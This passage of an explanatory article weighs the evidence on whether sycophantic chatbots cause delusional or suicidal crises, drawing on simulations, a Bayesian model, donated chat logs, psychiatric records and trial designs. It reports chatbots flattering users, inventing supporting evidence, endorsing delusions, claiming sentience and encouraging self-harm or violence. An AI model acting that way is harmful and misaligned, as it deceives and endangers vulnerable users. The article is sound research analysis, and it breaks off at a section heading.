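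In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, a model playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken. If a simulated Allan Brooks behaved like this, he would check his mathematics on the first evening. Flattery can't produce a spiral in a user who corrects their own false beliefs, so a simulation built on such a model would make sycophancy look safe.

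Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better, responding to agreement and disagreement about as strongly as people did, though they objected far more often overall. The study is also limited because language models labelled the messages and the real users were ordinary ChatGPT customers who weren't necessarily in distress.

Simulated patients can also err in the opposite direction. SIM-VAIL's patients had instructions to keep pursuing what they wanted, while a real person might get bored, fall asleep or be interrupted. Clinicians found 80% of the SIM-VAIL exchanges broadly plausible or better, but a plausible message may not be what a real patient would have written next.

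All this also affects the chatbot's replies, because they depend on the user's messages. Simulation is still a good way to find dangerous replies before customers do. OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a required test for sycophancy, and even crude simulated users might have exposed the problem. A company can fix a reply that endorses a delusion without knowing how many people it would have harmed. But anyone studying what causes crises wants that number, and simulation can't provide it because it involves no real people who could be harmed.

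### How sycophancy could mislead a rational person

A mathematical model replaces both the person and the chatbot with rules. Chandra and colleagues used such a model to ask whether sycophancy could mislead an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes her mind exactly as probability theory prescribes.

In their example, a woman is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

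1. She voices an opinion. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time and says the opposite 40% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two news items. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
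4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

Say she starts at 50% and happens to voice the fear that vaccines are dangerous. The sycophantic chatbot reports an alarming item. She reasons that alarming news would turn up 3/5 of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 of the time if they were safe. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5}$$

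Each alarming report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each comforting report divides them by 1.5. Her confidence depends on how many more alarming reports than comforting ones she has received:

| Alarming reports minus comforting ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
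| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Her progress down the table will be uneven, because at 60% she still voices the opposite opinion two times in five, and the chatbot then pushes her back. But the surer she becomes, the more often she voices the fear and the more support she gets for it. The first few remarks largely determine which opinion she ends up with, so the same process would make a woman who happened to begin with the other opinion confident that vaccines are safe.

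Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood at some point when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence, compared with almost none when it was impartial.

### The assumption behind the spiral

The woman's arithmetic is correct, but like the rational player in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, she wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses its evidence impartially. If it always invents support for her fears, that support should leave her odds unchanged, but she multiplies them by 1.5 each time.

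Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helps less than one might expect. When it has two true items to choose from, at least one will be alarming $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$ of the time, even though vaccines are safe. An impartial chatbot would give her an alarming item only 40% of the time. If vaccines were dangerous, the 64% chance would rise to 84%, so an alarming report from the flattering but truthful chatbot should multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by $0.84/0.64 \approx 1.3$, but she still multiplies them by 1.5, the correct factor for an impartial chatbot.

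She also updates too little when the chatbot doesn't agree with her. If she voices her fear and the chatbot reports good news, both items must have been good news. She should divide her odds by 2.25, but again she uses 1.5. In the simulations, truthful sycophants caused fewer spirals than ones that made things up, but still more than an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then tested a version in which the user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often it does so during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, though at some levels of sycophancy they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot.

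Spirals had to become rare among users who understand the chatbot correctly, because when such users are 99% sure of something, they are right at least 99% of the time. If vaccines were equally likely at the outset to be safe or dangerous, and are in fact safe, then at most about 1 in 99 of these users could ever become 99% sure they are dangerous. This limit is an average over all the levels of sycophancy the user thinks possible. Large numbers of spirals therefore require misplaced trust. Brooks carried on despite his suspicions, which is possible but unusual in the informed version of the model.

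The 50% starting point also matters, because few people begin by giving even odds to the idea that they are a prophet. Somebody who gave it one chance in a million would need 46 more confirmations than contradictions to become 99% sure. In the model, she would also voice the idea only about once in a million rounds, so the chatbot would hardly ever have a chance to endorse it. The model can explain how someone becomes certain of an idea she already suspects is true, but something else has to cause an outlandish suspicion, such as mania, grief, lack of sleep or a suggestion from the chatbot.

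Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other features of these cases, including excessive use and withdrawal from other people. Their result shows that a spiral is possible without illness or careless thinking. It can't establish whether that happened to Brooks, because the equations contain no information about him.

### Chat logs from 19 people

The most detailed evidence about real spirals comes from the people who lived through them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project. A review board approved the research, which asked people for existing records and did not give anyone a chatbot to use.

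The logs contain 391,562 messages, far too many to read closely. The team listed 28 features to look for, such as delusional statements or claims that the chatbot was conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label them. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

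The logs, unlike any simulation, show that commercial chatbots did write such things to people who were deluded or suicidal, over thousands of messages. For some participants, journalists had also confirmed the events outside the conversation.

The logs are much weaker evidence of cause because of how the researchers chose them. Everyone in the sample either believed that a chatbot had done harm or had relatives who believed it. Moore and colleagues also left out logs with no sign of delusions, which was reasonable for a study of what delusional conversations contain. But as a result, the sample includes nobody who used a chatbot just as heavily and came to no harm.

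Without such people, even the figure of 80% is hard to interpret. Let $S$ mean that a user's chatbot is highly sycophantic. Sycophancy is associated with crises only if crises are more common among users with such a chatbot than among users in general, and

$$\frac{P(\text{crisis} \mid S)}{P(\text{crisis})} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{crisis})}{P(S)}$$

Suppose the logs showed that 80% of people in crisis had a highly sycophantic chatbot. If only 20% of all users had one, crises would be four times as common among those users as among users in general, but if 80% of all users had one, there would be no association. The logs can show how many people in crisis had such a chatbot, but not how many users overall did. More donated transcripts would help only if some came from people who had not been in crisis.

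A similar problem affects the most suggestive pattern in the data. Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or affection. Moore and colleagues mention that the affection may have kept people talking, but also that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express affection and to stay.

### Does the user lead or the chatbot?

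Chat logs record who wrote what first, so they can help to show whether the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. A toy version of the idea needs only two equations. Let $u_t$ be the strength of the user's false belief at exchange $t$, and $c_t$ the strength of the chatbot's endorsement. The user keeps a share $a$ of her belief from one exchange to the next and gains something from the endorsement. The chatbot, in turn, endorses in proportion to what she expresses:

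$$u_{t+1} = a\,u_t + b\,c_t, \qquad c_t = g\,u_t$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $u_{t+1} = (a + bg)\,u_t$. If $a = 0.9$ and there is no endorsement, the belief fades by 10% per exchange. With the same $a$, $b = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, it grows by 10% per exchange. The belief can grow without either side doing anything dramatic, but it would fade if either stopped responding to the other.

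Researchers could estimate $b$ and $g$ by checking whether strong endorsements tend to come before stronger delusions, and whether strong delusions tend to come before stronger endorsements. In Moore and colleagues' logs, declarations of affection tend to appear shortly before or after messages in which the chatbot claims to be sentient, as one would expect if each encouraged the other. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, chatbots claimed to have a mind 10.9 points more often after the user had treated them as having one, but users were only 2.1 points more likely to treat a chatbot as having a mind after it had claimed to have one. The 2.1-point figure will be too low if real people are more impressionable than simulated ones.

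Even a clear sequence in real logs would not prove that the chatbot was responsible. A manic episode builds over days whether or not anyone encourages it. A chatbot that picks up on early hints of an idea might endorse it shortly before the user states it outright, so the endorsement would seem to cause a change that was already under way. The logs also come only from conversations that went wrong, so they leave out those in which a chatbot endorsed a strange idea and the user dismissed it.

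### Case reports

Clinicians can examine a patient's sleep, medication and medical history as well as the conversation with the chatbot. Joseph Pierre and his colleagues at UCSF published the case of the young woman who hoped a chatbot could resurrect her brother. Her delusions went away in hospital with antipsychotic medication but came back three months later.

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they pay close attention to whether the reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient resumes it. The woman relapsed after going back to long sessions with chatbots, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her prescribed stimulants. Any of these three changes could have brought the psychosis back, alone or in combination. To isolate the chatbot's effect, a doctor would have had to return her to it and change nothing else, which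 would be indefensible.

A single case can sometimes be more conclusive. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had become paranoid and started to hallucinate. He had been using a toxic substitute for table salt for three months, after consulting ChatGPT about his diet. Blood tests found the poison, which doctors have long known can cause psychosis, and he recovered with treatment. This evidence leaves little doubt about what made him ill. The chatbot's role is less certain, because the doctors never saw his conversation and couldn't tell exactly what advice he had received.

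Delusions that develop through conversation leave no comparable evidence in the blood. Case reports are also selected twice, because a patient has to reach a clinician who asks about chatbots, and the clinician has to find the case unusual enough to publish. These reports are useful for drawing attention to a possible danger and showing which other risks were present, but they cannot show how often the harm occurs.

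### Danish psychiatric records

Searching medical records avoids part of this problem because it covers a whole group of patients, not just the striking cases that get reported. Olsen and colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is about 0.07%. This matches OpenAI's figure for possible mania or psychosis only by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The Danish figure includes only cases in which the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician thought it worth recording, so it is not a rate of harm. Many clinicians probably never asked, particularly in the earlier notes, so the true number could be much higher.

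The true figure could also be lower. If a man with schizophrenia tells his psychiatrist that ChatGPT agrees he is under surveillance, the note may well count as possible harm. But he might have been just as convinced without ChatGPT, as many patients were before it existed. The notes record the clinician's impression and usually don't include the conversation with ChatGPT.

The study is most useful as evidence that chatbots come up in the care of people with serious mental illness, as well as in lawsuits and newspapers. It provides no evidence about people like Brooks, who had no psychiatric record to search. It also can't show whether chatbots make psychiatric patients worse on the whole. Researchers would have to compare relapses among patients who used chatbots with relapses among similar patients who didn't, and the notes don't reliably record which patients used them.

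## Are experiments blind to what causes crisis cases?

Medical records rarely show whether a chatbot made a patient worse, and a randomised trial that could show it would have to put some patients at risk. This dilemma is the basis for a more general claim, structural blindness: experiments miss the causes of crisis cases because of what the method may do to people, and not merely because nobody has looked. The argument has three premises:

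1. Crises arise under crisis conditions: a vulnerable user, prolonged use and emotionally intense conversation.
2. Ethics rules keep trials that might harm people out of those conditions.
3. Nobody can learn what causes crises without such trials.

If all three are true, neither experiments nor any other method can find the causes of crises. But ethics rules block fewer trials than the argument assumes, and scientists have established the cause of a deadly disease without giving it to anyone.

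### Do crises need crisis conditions?

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post about the study, reports that they found 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms a chatbot seemed to have made worse, or 0.013% of the 215,712 people who had received mental-health care there.

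The researchers sorted these patients by the role the chatbot had played, using a psychiatric typology with four roles. Its creator explains some of them in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). A catalyst triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, while an amplifier worsens symptoms the person already has. A co-author helps build a story that encourages risky actions, and the chatbot is an object if the delusion is about it. The Vanderbilt team counted 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and one co-author, according to *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

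Vulnerability seems to matter, since the researchers thought the chatbot had started the illness in only three cases. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis. Only the other 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 7 of the 18 amplifier patients were in a first episode. Presumably their thinking was already distorted when the chatbot began to agree with it. A trial that excluded people with a history of psychosis would have admitted them.

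First episodes were much less common among patients who used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes (3 of 17). This may mean that people are most susceptible when they first fall ill and don't yet recognise what is happening. It may also mean that doctors ask new patients more questions about their recent lives.

Like the Danish records, these mention a chatbot only if somebody brought it up, and they include few people like Allan Brooks. The typology's creator told the Harvard Gazette that the catalyst role is "very hard to prove", especially from media reports.

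Many crisis cases involve very long sessions, which are otherwise unusual, at least among teenagers. Fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. But some of the long sessions in crisis cases may have been symptoms of mania.

The first premise is probably right about most of the known cases, but the causes may also operate outside crisis conditions. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, a chatbot that confirmed people's guesses made them surer of a false rule within minutes, although they were ordinary adults with nothing at stake.

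### Which trials do ethics rules block?

Ethics committees have approved trials with suicidal participants, trials lasting weeks, and trials with personal conversations. They could hardly approve a trial that assigns people at risk to a chatbot the researchers expect to make them worse, because those people would risk serious harm for no benefit. The second premise is true of such a trial, but not of every trial under crisis conditions.

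Dohnány and colleagues think chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs. They call for "controlled, ethically approved patient studies" to help test chatbots, and evidently believe ethics committees would allow some of these studies.

Ethics also can't explain all the gaps in the evidence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that long-term studies have not shown how chatbot use affects people with existing cognitive distortions, or whether it leads to relapse, and that few studies separate their results by diagnosis, symptoms or length of use. Following patients who already use chatbots would expose them to little additional risk. Separating results is even easier if a team has already collected the relevant information, though small groups may give very uncertain answers.

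### How scientists learned that smoking causes cancer

Scientists know that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Sick people may misremember how much they smoked, so Doll and Hill then recorded the smoking habits of about 40,000 British doctors and tracked who died. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer more than 20 times as often as non-smokers. Lighter smokers fell in between, and people who had quit were at lower risk than those who kept smoking.

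The statistician Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of randomised experiments, was not convinced that smoking caused cancer. He suggested that the same genes might give people a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to develop cancer. He also raised the possibility that the early stages of cancer led people to smoke.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out what the genetic explanation would require. Let $S$ mean that a person smokes and $G$ that she carries the suspected gene. If smoking itself does nothing, and smokers get lung cancer $R$ times as often only because more of them have the gene, then

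$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(G \mid \text{not } S)} \ge R$$

With $R = 9$, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of such a gene. Other scientists had produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice, which supplied a plausible mechanism. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

Randomised trials came later and tested removing the hazard. In one North American trial of 5,887 smokers with early lung disease, researchers offered some participants intensive help to quit. Over about 14 years, that group had a lower death rate than the smokers who received usual care.

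The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, but the same case would be harder to make against chatbots. Suppose a survey found that people who chat for more than three hours a day become psychotic four times as often as other people. Cornfield's inequality implies that a hidden cause could explain the whole difference only if it were at least four times as common among heavy users as among everyone else. Early mania might well be that much more common among them. Fisher's idea that the disease comes first was far-fetched for men who started smoking at 17 and fell ill at 60, but it is one of the leading explanations when a man starts talking to a chatbot all night and is in hospital three weeks later.

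Lung cancer was rare among non-smokers, and a pathologist could confirm it under a microscope. Psychosis, by contrast, has many known causes, and doctors diagnose it from what people say and do. Researchers also can't test chatbots on animals, as they tested tobacco tar on mice.

Chatbots also vary more than cigarettes, because their replies depend on what the user writes and companies replace their models often. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations. Some of these cases involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Outside researchers would probably need OpenAI's help to test that model on anyone, even in a safe experiment.

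Timing can also easily mislead about GPT-4o's role. In the Vanderbilt records, 85.7% of the documented interactions came after the model's release in May 2024, but that period made up more than half of the time the researchers searched, and many more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT appeared in only 53.6% of the cases.

In some ways, chatbots are easier to study than cigarettes. Crises can develop within weeks, so researchers would not have to wait decades for results. Chat logs also record exactly what a person was exposed to, whereas Doll and Hill had to rely on what people told them about their smoking. According to López González, UCSF and Stanford researchers planned to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether illness or heavy chatbot use tends to come first, although the order alone would not establish the cause.

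### Where a trial has no data

The argument for structural blindness has a more precise statistical form. The effect of a chatbot depends on who uses it, for how long and what they talk about. Let $x$ describe a person, $h$ the hours of conversation and $c$ its content, and let $Y$ be a measure of delusional thinking. The effect is

$$\tau(x,h,c) = E\big[\,Y(h,c) - Y(0) \mid x\,\big]$$

where $Y(0)$ is the outcome without the chatbot. To estimate this effect directly, a trial needs participants of that kind who have some chance of getting that length and type of conversation:

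$$P(h,c \mid x) > 0$$

Statisticians call this requirement positivity. It fails for a grieving woman who has barely slept for a week if no trial would give someone like her 100 hours with a chatbot that agrees with everything she says. In that case, her probability of receiving that exposure is zero, and recruiting ten thousand more people under the same rules would not change it. Any estimate for her has to be extrapolated by assuming how results from other people, shorter conversations or milder topics carry over.

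One tempting assumption is that the effects add up. Researchers could study vulnerable people in short conversations, ordinary people over several months and intense conversations that last ten minutes. They could then add the three results together. Let $V$, $L$ and $I$ each equal 1 if the user is vulnerable, the use is long or the conversation is intense, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chatbot raises the risk of a crisis by

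$$\beta_1 V + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 I + \gamma\,VLI$$

If each $\beta$ is 0.1 percentage points, each study would find a 0.1-point increase, and the researchers would predict a 0.3-point increase for someone with all three conditions. But if $\gamma$ is 5 points, the true increase would be 5.3 points. The last term is zero whenever any of the conditions is missing, so none of the three studies could detect it.

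Nobody knows how large $\gamma$ is, but it could plausibly be large. Someone prone to mania may stay up to talk about an exciting idea, lose sleep, become more manic and find the idea more exciting still. Someone who talked for only ten minutes a day would not lose sleep, and someone not prone to mania who stayed up might just be tired the next morning.

### Two curves that agree for three hours

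Extrapolating from short conversations to long ones is risky even for a single kind of person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a participant who attended all 20 sessions talked to the chatbot for about 1.7 to 3.3 hours. Imagine that conversation raises belief in some false idea, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that there are two theories about how. In one, the effect levels off:

$$f(h) = \frac{10h}{h+10}$$

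In the other, it keeps rising at the same rate:

$$g(h) = 0.8h$$

| Hours of conversation | Effect if it levels off | Effect if it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 13 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 |

Over the range of the Kirk trial, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.2 points. Many of the trial's estimates on 100-point scales had a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, so a study of that size could not tell the curves apart. After 100 hours, or a little over three hours a day for a month, one theory predicts a slightly more credulous person and the other a near-total change of mind.

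The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Either curve would fit a team's data well, so the prediction for 100 hours would depend almost entirely on which curve the team chose.

The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues talked to ChatGPT for about 13 hours, and at that level of use the two curves are nearly 5 points apart. One person is not enough to measure that difference, and participants chose their own hours. Still, the trial suggests that results for light users don't always hold for heavier ones. At average levels of use, people with a neutral-voice chatbot reported less problematic use than people who typed, but this advantage shrank or reversed among those who talked for longer.

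### Strong and weak blindness

If the effect keeps rising, a large enough three-hour trial would find a small increase in belief. This is weak blindness, in which the trial detects the cause but cannot predict how much damage it does after 100 hours.

Now suppose the chatbot has no effect for the first 20 hours and then raises belief by a point an hour. After 100 hours, belief would again have risen by 80 points. But a three-hour trial would give the same results as a trial of a harmless chatbot, however many people took part. This is strong blindness, in which the cause has no detectable effect at any dose that a committee would permit.

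The effect may be delayed. Nobody loses much sleep by chatting for ten minutes a day, but a few weeks without sleep can make a susceptible person manic. The chatbot may also change during a long conversation in ways that participants in a short trial would never see. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests often use short simulated conversations, while real ones can span days and give a model more opportunity to pick up new behaviour from what the user has written.

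However, researchers can study changes in the chatbot without putting anyone at risk. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played a worker and another played the chatbot. The more paranoid either one was, the more paranoid the other became. The result reveals little about people, but it shows how readily the chatbot adapts. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those figures come from OpenAI itself, but outsiders could run similar tests.

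The evidence from people favours weak blindness, at least for attachment. In the Kirk trial, a month with a friendlier chatbot made participants 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session made a difference of 1.3 points, which could be chance. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to stay and say goodbye as people who had talked to it once, though the team did not randomly assign people between the two studies. People assigned to emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people assigned to politics in the first week, and 9 points more comfortable by the fourth. These signs of growing attachment all appeared within about three hours of conversation.

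It is much harder to say where they lead. The same participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with the friendlier versions. Over 100 hours, some people might become dependent on the chatbot if their growing attachment continued, or get bored and stop using it if their disappointment did. The trial therefore leaves both the direction and the size of the effect uncertain.

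Attachment is also different from delusion, and none of the main results that Kirk and colleagues report concerns paranoid or delusional thinking, although a rise in the belief that AI is conscious may be distantly related. An ethics committee would have little reason to object if a similar trial added a short questionnaire about unusual beliefs. A slight rise in scores would be evidence against strong blindness. If scores didn't rise, the result would fit strong blindness but also the simpler explanation that the chatbot was harmless.

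The strong claim that experiments are blind to what causes crisis cases is hard to refute with trials, because its supporters expect every permitted trial to find nothing and can dismiss a positive result as some other, milder effect. They need evidence from elsewhere that the effect exists, such as chat logs or a pattern in medical records.

### Are crises just too rare?

Trials may also miss crises because crises are uncommon. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates.

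The 0.07% figure counts people whom OpenAI's system flagged, not people whom ChatGPT harmed, and some of them may not have been ill. OpenAI warns that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. For example, if 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and the system detected 80% of them, it would correctly flag 0.04% of users. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.03% of everyone else, the total would be 0.07%, and about 43% of the people flagged would be false alarms.

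Hospital records do not give a firm rate either. The share of Danish psychiatric patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them was about five times the Vanderbilt figure. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the Danish researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They also looked for any harm to mental health, while the Vanderbilt team counted only worsening psychosis. The gap is probably due more to differences between the two searches than to differences between the two countries.

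Even with these problems, OpenAI's estimate can show roughly how large a trial would have to be. Suppose 0.07% of people with one chatbot show signs of psychosis or mania, and a worse chatbot doubles that to 0.14%. The invented protocol's formula, with the same 80% chance of detection and two-sided 5% level, gives the size of each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.0007(0.9993)+0.0014(0.9986)]}{(0.0007)^2} \approx 33{,}600$$

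The trial would need about 67,000 people in total. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

A longer trial might need fewer people, because 0.07% is the rate for a single week. If the system flagged entirely different people each week, the rate over four weeks would be 0.28%, and about 8,400 people per group would be enough. If it flagged the same people every week, the rate would still be 0.07%. OpenAI has not said which case is closer to the truth.

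A trial of the usual size can say very little about events this rare. Suppose that none of the 2,028 people in the Kirk trial had a psychotic episode. The highest rate $p$ that is reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{2028} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.15\%$. That is slightly more than double OpenAI's estimate, so a trial with no episodes would not rule out a chatbot that doubles the rate. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of this size would have no cases 24% of the time. At double the rate, it would still have none 6% of the time.

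A large enough trial would overcome the rarity of crisis cases, but it could still leave out their causes. For example, a trial in which a million people each talked to a chatbot for ten minutes would show nothing about what happens after 100 hours.

In practice, ethics limits make rare outcomes harder to study. Medical researchers who study a rare outcome usually recruit people at high risk of it. At the crisis rates in the invented protocol, 1% and 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group instead of 33,600. But an ethics committee would be least willing to let researchers expose those people to a suspected hazard. Researchers who recruit ordinary adults instead need about 15 times as many participants, which few can afford.

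### Money, companies and choice of topic

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 67,200 people for 20 ten-minute conversations each would cost about £2.7 million. Paying them for 100 hours of conversation each would cost about £81 million, which hardly any university team could raise, even with ethics approval.

A company that sells a chatbot would not have to pay anyone to use it. 67,200 people are less than 0.01% of OpenAI's weekly users, and the company's report on teenagers shows that it can already measure how long people chat. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the lack of knowledge about chatbots and mental health on large technology companies' deliberate secrecy. Secrecy is a good explanation for not knowing how common crises are among heavy users, which OpenAI could probably investigate from its existing records. It is a weaker explanation for not knowing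 whether the chatbot caused those crises, because if users choose how long they chat, a company's records have the same problem as any survey.

Researchers' interests explain another part of the gap, since people who study political persuasion want to learn about voters rather than delusions. Timing also explains some of it. Fang and colleagues published their trial in March 2025, and Kirk and colleagues began theirs in April, the month Adam Raine died. Both teams had chosen their questions before most of the crisis cases became public. Trials designed in response to those cases would take time to plan, approve, run and publish, so their absence so far is weak evidence that anyone has forbidden them.

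These explanations can be separated by asking what would happen if researchers had unlimited money and wanted to study crises.

| Missing evidence | Main obstacle | Would money and interest be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional thinking measured in month-long trials | Choice of questions | Yes, at little cost |
| Results separated by diagnosis and hours of use | Choice of analysis, small groups | Mostly |
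| Whether one chatbot doubles a rate of 0.07% | Rarity and cost | Yes, if researchers had no strong reason to expect harm |
| Effects of 100 hours with an ordinary chatbot | Cost, and participants who lose interest | Partly, with safeguards |
| Effects of 100 hours with a chatbot that endorses early delusions | Ethics | No |

Ethics rules are the decisive obstacle only for the trial in the last row. That trial would be the closest match to the most serious delusion cases, so researchers have to study those cases with other methods.

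## Which experiments could study crisis mechanisms without causing harm?

Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to spend 100 hours with a harmful chatbot, but they can enrol those who already spend that long with one. The trial can then randomly give half of them a change that might protect them, as in the revised version of the invented protocol.

Such a trial could even detect an effect that experiments on healthy volunteers would miss. In the earlier example, each crisis condition alone raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but all three together raised it by 5.3. Shortening the conversations of people with all three conditions would cut their risk by 5.1 points, to 0.2. Lengthening the conversations of healthy volunteers would raise their risk by only 0.1 points.

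This reasoning assumes that the harm fades when its cause stops. If a chatbot has already entrenched someone's delusion by agreeing with it for a month, a better chatbot may not shift it, and the trial would wrongly suggest that the old chatbot had no effect. Researchers would need to enrol people early, before their delusions become fixed.

### Two weeks without a chatbot

The simplest protective change to test is having people stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Stanford University's review board approved the study.

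Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. This group also reported seeing more people in person. Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not detectably change. People who had used ChatGPT for more months benefited more, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference.

The trial is easy to defend because nobody received a chatbot they hadn't chosen, and anyone could go back to AI if they gave up a bonus. It also estimates the effect of doing without AI, which the MIT and OpenAI trial couldn't do. But it can't show which feature of ChatGPT matters, and 84% of participants used it mostly for productivity. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which Allan Brooks would probably have refused to do in his third week.

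Dropout also differed between the groups, with about 26% of the one-day group leaving before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This may be because the one-day group's bonus was $5.71, while the two-week group's was $80. An analysis that adjusted for the difference in dropout gave similar results.

### Less flattery or shorter sessions

To separate the suspected causes, researchers could randomise heavy users twice. One coin toss decides whether a person's chatbot becomes less sycophantic, and another decides whether it imposes breaks. Let $Y_{sb}$ be the average outcome, with $s = 1$ for less sycophancy and $b = 1$ for breaks. Then

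$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

measures whether reducing sycophancy has a different effect on people who also take breaks. If sycophancy does most of its damage late at night, it should matter less once the breaks are in place.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives some idea of what to expect, although it added sycophancy for ordinary adults instead of removing it for heavy users. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble. Removing sycophancy might therefore help ordinary users only a little.

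It might also be unpopular. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using. Some participants in a protective trial would probably switch to a more flattering competitor.

Microsoft set a precedent for forced breaks in 2023, when it temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after acknowledging that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone, as Morrin recounts. But a forced break may not protect people. Morrin points out that psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt the help a crisis line gives. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to cut off a distressed person at midnight, so there is equipoise. A trial could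 compare a reminder after an hour with a pause until morning, and measure that night's sleep. The trial would not record what people did in other apps during the pause.

### Releasing a safety feature in stages

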